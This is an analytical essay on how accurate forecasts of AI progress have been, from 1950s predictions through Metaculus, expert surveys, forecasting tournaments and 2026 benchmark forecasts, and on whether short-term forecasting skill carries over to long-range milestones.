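| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| Around mid-2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
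| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The probabilities changed less dramatically than the fall from 2050 to 2026 in little more than three years, which makes the crowd look as if it kept underreacting to the same news. Around mid-2022, forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of weakly general AI by October 2042. By July 2025, Anthony's question had an upper quartile of May 2030, which put that chance above 75 per cent. A rational forecaster who starts at 50 per cent can have as much as a two-in-three chance of reaching 75 per cent at some point, so the rise is not unusual.

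The crowd also grew, from about 20 forecasters to 747 according to The Decoder, and newcomers can move a median without anyone changing their mind. Forecasts on the two questions moved together, so they amount to little more than one observation. A prediction in 2023 that the forecast date for weakly general AI would keep moving earlier would have been wrong for most of the next three years.

Between July 2025 and July 2026, forecasters' median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, but a rough calculation suggests that they had come to expect faster progress. In July 2025, they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50 per cent by 2 May 2027 and 75 per cent by 9 May 2030. Straight lines between those points put about 36 per cent of the probability before 26 July 2026. Someone who learned only that the milestone hadn't arrived by then would split the remaining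 64 per cent in half, which gives a new median around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was earlier, in August 2028.

By 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median had moved earlier again, by almost a year, and the lower quartile was 23 September 2026. A quarter of the probability therefore lay on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system qualified and that the judges would backdate the milestone. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

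The crowd gave a 25 per cent chance by December 2025. That date has passed, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 unless the judges backdate the milestone that far. The 2023 forecast of a 50 per cent chance by January 2026 gets 0.25. Both forecasts concern the same question, which is still open, so their scores can't show whether the crowd is calibrated.

LEAP could eventually provide a cleaner test of drift, because it surveys the same panel repeatedly and collects their reasons. But this test has barely begun, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel repeated a question from its first wave for the first time in the results published in June 2026.

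## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Computer scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the early dates have passed. Surveys, tournaments and panels have since recorded narrower forecasts, and enough of these have resolved to show large errors in both directions.

### Early claims

Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, tracked down many early predictions to read them in context. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date. Marvin Minsky, another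 pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

These predictions were all far too early, but the most quoted ones make the field look more confident than it was. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also made other factual errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1960, Simon claimed that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but he also forecast that people would keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This context softens Simon's claim about jobs, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

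In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said later. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so more than half of the respondents were too early. The largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, may still be right.

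One generation of AI researchers did most of the overpromising, though people often accuse every generation of it. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the year the predictor considered 50 per cent likely, if there was one, and otherwise the midpoint of a range. For a survey he took the median answer, so a survey of dozens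 of people counted the same as one person's prediction.

The predicted arrival dates for AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions by "experts" (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 by "non-experts" (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been a similar number of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

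AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were those marked "expert authority", a label for how the predictor had arrived at the date. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

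| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though some are very small. People who work on AGI presumably chose the field partly because they thought it could succeed soon, so their optimism is weak evidence that it will.

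The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of it came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys give median dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements do. This would happen if people who think AI is near are more likely to say so. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, notes that "human-level AI" could mean anything from a near-perfect copy of a person to software that can do a person's job for less money.

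The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 might be just as wrong, but could not appear among the failures. Even after all these corrections, the predictions still disagree widely. If they are often fifty years apart, many must be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives.

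### Dates for particular tasks

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers are easier to check because they ask about particular tasks as well as human-level AI. The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 tasks. The paper on it, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), pointed out that many of these tasks had forecast dates within a decade and so would test the experts' accuracy. In about 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecast date for each task with what had happened.

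The forecasts seemed remarkably accurate. The median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, the year Alexander judged that it happened. He counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that were late.

In his table, eleven tasks had a median forecast date of 2023 or earlier. If the forecasts were well calibrated, at least half of those tasks should have happened by then, and five had. The other six were fluent translation, telephone banking, folding laundry and three kinds of video game, including *Angry Birds*. Six tasks with later median dates had also happened, and most involved speech, code or answering questions. Researchers had overestimated AI at games and housework and underestimated it at language, and these errors cancelled out in the total number of tasks achieved.

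AI Impacts asked the same questions again in summer 2022, and 740 researchers answered. Alexander found that nine of the 32 tasks had happened earlier than the new medians and none later, but none could have been late when he checked, because the earliest new median was 2024. Eight of the nine happened before the year by which the researchers had given them even a 10 per cent chance, which is a fairer criticism of the forecasts than the absence of late tasks.

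Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Another five came with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Because one product achieved all five, they amount to little more than one surprise. But the researchers were also poor at judging which tasks were easiest. The correlation between the expected and actual order in which AI achieved the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2.

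Alexander's explanation is that respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem and gave much the same wait whenever anyone asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median date moved later by three years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because a seven-year wait happened to be correct for the essay milestone in 2016 but would have been wrong in 2022.

In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022, it had moved up to 2037. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If even one of those proofs is worthy of a top journal, even the 2022 forecast was more than a decade too late.

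### Benchmark contests and the 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on two tests for language models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects. He reviewed the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. After the first year, the actual scores lay in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt and the experts he had spoken to had also guessed too low.

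After the first year's forecasts proved too low, everyone should have raised their next ones, but they did not raise them enough. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters also underestimated the 2023 scores, and experts underestimated them by more.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters and domain experts the same two tests. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

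| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the ratios for the four results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models over the same three years, so it is safer to count them as one or two surprises. The experts also did badly, giving every result less than a 50% chance.

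Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An educated public sample did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

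Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done worse than either group, so the result doesn't support assuming that AI won't change.

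Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. This is a modest result for a tournament that lasted months, though it means that anyone without a crowd of forecasters can easily extrapolate the trend instead.

Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

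Alexander cites a larger analysis, by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, which compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus scored better than the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions, an advantage about 70 per cent as large (Alexander calls it about half). AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it, but 56 questions are too few to tell which.

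### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel underestimated progress, even though they had seen the earlier surprises. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and most of the panel forecast a lower score. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

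Todd blames part of his error on how he read scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who reads the first as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10 to rise to only 12. This mistake matters most for new, hard tests, where early scores are so low that the gains look negligible.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts show a different problem. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told respondents that the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours and asked what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' forecast implies 1.2 doublings over the rest of the year, or one about every seven months, which matches the older, slower trend.

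On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Lee puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, so the experts' forecast for December now implied growth of only 10 per cent in nearly eight months. Part of the error came from using a baseline that was about to go out of date. Because one release can double the record, forecasters should allow for existing models that nobody has measured yet.

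Respondents to the same survey also forecast when the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours by about February 2027, so the experts' forecast implied a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of 2022, so neither group has been reliably ahead of the other.

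AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the coming year (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The questions covered scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, among other measures. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so forecasts from before and after the news can be compared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that the organisers recruited mainly through X and their own newsletter, and that respondents tended to be junior, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to think a catastrophe likely. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected.

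Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. If the ranking were random, the chance of two given people both finishing in the top 14 would be about 1 in 1,000. Epoch AI picked these two after seeing the ranking, which weakens the calculation, but the result still suggests that some people are better than others at short-term AI questions.

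The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and points out that it described the course of events the group thought most likely, which was faster than its median forecast.

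The authors were grading themselves, as Todd was. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that people who predicted later dates did badly. However, he plainly reports specific misses. For example, he gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027, and now calls that "woefully off".

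### Claims that came too early

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were the most inclined to underestimate recent progress, followed by AI experts. He finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). Six months later the first part had not come true. The forecast is hard to grade exactly, because there is no agreed way to count the world's code, and AI's share of the code at one company could be very different from its share elsewhere. But a forecast covering such a short period should have allowed for the time that other firms take to change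 how they work.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The longer deadline falls in 2026, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Even if he had been right about reading scans, his advice would not have followed, because a program can read a particular kind of scan very well without being able to do the rest of a radiologist's job.

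Todd notes that most forecasters were rightly more cautious about the economy as a whole. Those who predicted sudden change were mostly prominent individuals. Intelligibberish lists mass job displacement among the predictions heads of AI companies were making in September 2025.

Sceptics have also scored their own forecasts. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, says that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 proved correct. How impressive this is depends on how hard the events were to predict. Marcus also graded the predictions himself, and some, such as that "the economics look dubious", leave a lot to his judgement. He did less well on mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress that AI then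 made.

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. He usually expects new technology to take longer than its makers claim, and many of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen. This format is useful because it makes a sceptic's prediction clearly wrong if, for example, a driverless service or a household robot arrives before the date he gave.

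### The State of AI Report's grades

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record than most. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018, each meant to come true within about a year, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial hits. The latest set was one of its worst, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

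The authors don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so their hit rate of 48 per cent can't show whether they are overconfident. That rate would be poor for predictions they considered near certain but good for ones they thought had a 20 per cent chance. They say that most of their predictions were of unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. The same objection applies to any sceptic who mainly predicts that things will not happen within a year.

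In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the State of AI Report forecasters were harsh in giving themselves 5 out of 10 for one year, and could have claimed 7 or 8. Other grades were more lenient. The full list in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks as correct a forecast that small image models would match the best accuracy of the time, although the model reached 89.53 per cent against a target of 90.88.

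In 22 of the 23 misses, the authors had predicted an event that didn't happen in time. Some of these events happened later. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China. They marked the prediction as a miss in 2019, but chips had become central to export controls by 2022. The other miss was a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when in fact it roughly doubled to $3 billion.

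### Do people underestimate abilities and overestimate effects?

A common summary of this record is that people underestimate AI's future capabilities and overestimate its effects on the world. The table below sorts some of the forecasts to test this claim. "Over" means the forecaster expected more or faster change than occurred.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
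| **Ability** | | | | |
| Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Over |
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI folds laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 | Not by 2023 | Over |
| AI researchers | 2022 | AI gives better answers than an expert to open-ended factual questions by 2027 | 2022 | Under |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 9.7% average chance of four AI results | All four happened | Under |
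| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Pace of progress in the scenario | About 65% of it | Over |
| Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September | Under |
| **Use** | | | | |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Not in six months | Over |
| Most forecasters | 2025 | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Under |
| State of AI Report | 2025 | A major retailer makes over 5% of online sales through AI agents | No evidence of it | Over |
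| **Economic effect** | | | | |
| Hinton | 2016 | No need to train more radiologists | Hospitals still train them | Over |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38bn a year by September 2026 | About $65bn | Under |
| Superforecasters | By mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90bn a year by end of 2026 | $100bn by July | Under |
| Most forecasters | 2025 | No large effect on GDP or jobs by late 2026 | None | Correct |

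The first half of the summary holds for language, code and mathematics since about 2021, but not for the 1950s and 1960s or for the laundry forecast. The second half is less accurate, because revenue is an economic effect and forecasts underestimated it, including one scenario that overestimated the pace of AI progress. (The revenue figures are annual rates based on recent sales.) A better description is that recent forecasters have underestimated what AI companies produce and sell, while some prominent people have overestimated how quickly other firms, hospitals and workers would change.

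How accurate AI forecasts appear depends on which questions people chose to ask. A benchmark makes a good forecasting question when current models do badly on it. Suppose the best score is 5 per cent and a panel forecasts 15 for next year. The best score can't fall, so the forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 85 points too low. Benchmarks that attract forecasters also tend to attract developers, who raise the scores. A set of such questions will produce many large underestimates and few large overestimates, even if forecasters have no general bias towards underestimating AI.

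Year-ahead predictions err in the opposite direction. A prediction that an event will happen within twelve months can fail only by being too early. This explains most of the State of AI Report's 23 misses, and it affects any list of dated claims by company leaders. A "no earlier than" date such as Brooks's can fail only by being too late. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore compile opposite records, one of hype and one of excessive caution, by phrasing their predictions differently.

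The slant of benchmark questions doesn't explain the underestimates since 2021. If forecasters are well calibrated, the actual score should rarely land in the long upper tail of their forecasts, but in Steinhardt's contest it did so in the first year. The superforecasters' four underestimates in the 2022 tournament are also hard to attribute to bad luck, though a single error about language models could explain all four.

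A fair test of the wider claim needs a list of questions fixed in advance, covering robots, offices and hospitals as well as examinations, with forecasts that could prove too early or too late. AI Impacts' 2016 list comes closest for abilities, and by 2023 it showed as many tasks achieved later than forecast as earlier. No comparable list exists for effects on jobs and growth, where most of the evidence is quotable claims by famous people. A forecaster predicting next year's score on a prominent test of mathematics or coding has good reason to go above the panel's median, but the record doesn't justify the same correction for household robots or employment.

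## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to distant milestones?

Nobody has a scored record on transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived and most forecasts of it are still open. Anyone choosing between forecasts for 2050 has to rely on the forecasters' records on resolved questions, most of which covered a few years at most. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted how little work existed on long-range forecasting and proposed checking whether people who are well calibrated over a few years are also well calibrated beyond five. Some evidence now exists, but most of it comes from outside AI.

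### When a short record is relevant

A forecaster's track record is most useful when the same causes drive the old questions and the new one. Predicting next year's coding scores requires understanding how training methods and computing power improve models. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will transform the economy also needs a view on regulation, investment and how quickly firms reorganise. A good record on benchmarks is weak evidence of good judgement on those additional factors.

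The near-term and distant questions should also have similar probabilities. Someone who is reliable when they say 30 or 70 per cent may be unable to tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, and a tournament will rarely reveal this. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 38 independent events, another gives 0.1 per cent, and none of the events happens. That outcome is only 1.4 times as likely if the second forecaster is right as it is if the first is. It would take about 250 such questions, with none of the events happening, to favour the second forecaster by ten to one. In a passage quoted by *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1 per cent, and doubted that anyone would be patient enough or live long enough to finish one.

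Forecasting errors compound over longer horizons. Over six months a forecaster can usually assume that most of the world will stay the same, but over 25 years that assumption fails in ways that are hard to list in advance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

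A forecast of transformative AI by 2050 looks further ahead than a typical tournament question and depends on different causes. The most disputed forecasts of AI disasters also involve very small probabilities. The question is how much these differences should reduce the weight given to a forecaster's record on short-term questions.

### The 2022 tournament's null result

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century. Domain experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

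One way to choose between forecasters' long-run risk estimates is to compare their accuracy on questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute compared people's accuracy on early questions with their opinions about 2100, and nobody yet knows which opinions are accurate, so the comparison does not show whether short-run skill carries over. Skill could also matter a great deal without producing a correlation. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5 per cent, and good forecasters say anything from 3 to 8 per cent while poor ones range from 0.1 to 50. The good forecasters are neither consistently higher nor consistently lower than the others, so the correlation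 can be zero. Comparing how widely the estimates spread at each level of accuracy on the early questions would be a better check.

Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure skill well. If every event has a true chance of 50 per cent, one forecaster might always say 50 while another is always ten points off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The worse forecaster would have the better Brier score 31 per cent of the time after 38 independent questions, and 14 per cent of the time after 100. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) similarly found in simulations that even 100 questions were not enough to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. The tournament's 38 questions were also not independent.

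Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. If lasting skill accounts for a share s of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of r will appear as roughly r × √s. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.28 if skill accounted for half the variation, and as 0.13 if it accounted for only a tenth. With 169 participants, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.28 but not one of 0.13. Nearly all the people it compared were also good forecasters, which makes differences in skill harder to see.

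Still, superforecasters were not more accurate on this tournament's resolved questions. This null result rules out the popular argument that their low estimates of the risk deserve more weight because they have been more accurate. Participants who best predicted other participants' answers did give lower estimates of the risk from every source, but predicting a group's opinions is a different skill from predicting future events.

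The tournament was designed to allow a better test. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions that resolved by 2024 with accuracy on questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050, so the first direct comparison is about four years away.

### Forecasts made 25 years ago

One small study has run long enough to score 25-year forecasts. Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. After the last forecast period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

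The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rows show the score for predicting every case with the frequency observed afterwards, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
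| **Border changes** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Error increases partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for everyone, so it is fairer to compare forecasters with the base rate. On these rounded figures, the nuclear specialists had about two thirds less error than the base rate at ten years and half as much at 25 years. For borders, the improvement over the base rate fell from about a third to an eighth.

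The nuclear result is the best evidence that forecasting skill can extend decades ahead. In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who already have an advantage in the early years. But specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any horizon, so expertise that improves forecasts in one subject may not help in a neighbouring one.

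The study has serious weaknesses, and its authors list most of them. They picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a fighting chance". Participants judged about one country a minute, on a scale with nothing between 0 and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The specialists' success rests on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose status changed.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, and their answers show the risk of trusting a good record on rare disasters. Nuclear specialists gave war a 5 per cent chance within ten years, and generalists gave it 13 per cent. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions against the generalists' 0.73. The two groups' forecasts for the next century barely differed,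 at 40 and 42 per cent, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help in choosing between them.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trend in error to 50 and 100 years, using the curve

Brier score at horizon t = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^−β)

where α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5 and β controls how sharply it rises. On this curve, nuclear specialists would still beat a forecaster who always says 50 per cent a century ahead, while everyone's border forecasts would be no better than that soon after 50 years. This is a low bar. For an event that happens 12 per cent of the time, always saying 12 per cent scores 0.11 and always saying 50 scores 0.25. The curve also rests on only three horizons.

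If a risk is constant, a 20 per cent chance over five years becomes 36 per cent over ten and 67 per cent over 25. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula requires, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. The same consistency check works for AI, even though its hazard rate is unlikely to be constant. Someone who gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance by 2031 and 25 per cent by 2051 is implying that, if it hasn't arrived by 2031, it has only a 6 per cent chance of arriving by 2051. That could be right if current methods will either succeed soon or fail for good, but the forecaster should be able to give that reason.

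### Larger collections of old forecasts

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting rule to compare their forecasts with. He found no large, varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems.

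He then commissioned a study, with a target of at least 400 forecasts, but it disappointed him too. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The forecast was decent, since the true figure was 58.5 per cent, but the study marked it wrong because employment had passed 55 per cent five years early.

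Muehlhauser found more evidence in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where expert accuracy declined only slightly with longer horizons, although people often cite them as showing that it falls to chance within five years. The typical gap between experts' probabilities and the observed frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years and about 16 for forecasts of mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16 to 13 per cent. In the later Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters at 375 days did about as well as chance. These results are compatible with a slow decline, but they cover much shorter horizons than those that matter for AGI.

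The record of technology forecasts is less encouraging for long horizons. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter horizons did better, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study for the US Defense Department, in which trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. Muehlhauser doubts the random-guessing model that Fye and colleagues used as a benchmark, but this objection weakens claims that forecasters beat chance more than it weakens comparisons between methods.

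A forecast's accuracy can depend as much on its subject as on its horizon. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half to be good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. A likely reason is that computing hardware improved at a steady rate for decades. This gives some support to long-range forecasts of computing power, but much less to forecasts of what people will do with it.

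The success of quantitative methods also suggests a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades. A researcher can apply a rule such as "extend the last ten years' trend" to data up to 1970 and check its forecast for 1995 against what happened. This test doesn't work for human forecasters because they already know the outcome.

### Early questions that bear on late ones

Forecasters can also make near-term questions more relevant by choosing steps on the way to the distant milestone. Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting tournaments on such intermediate milestones. They suggest that people should revise any forecast of late AGI if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

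A conditional tree does this more systematically. The forecaster writes down an early question, the probability of each answer, and what the final forecast would be given each answer. Further questions can branch off from the answers. The best early questions are those whose answers would move the final forecast most on average, with each move weighted by the probability of that answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy by 2050 and wants a question that resolves by 2030.

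| Question | Chance of yes | 2050 forecast if yes | 2050 forecast if no | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI complete software projects of several weeks on its own? | 60% | 38% | 18% | 9.6 points |
| Will world output grow by more than 8% in one year? | 2% | 90% | 28.8% | 2.4 points |

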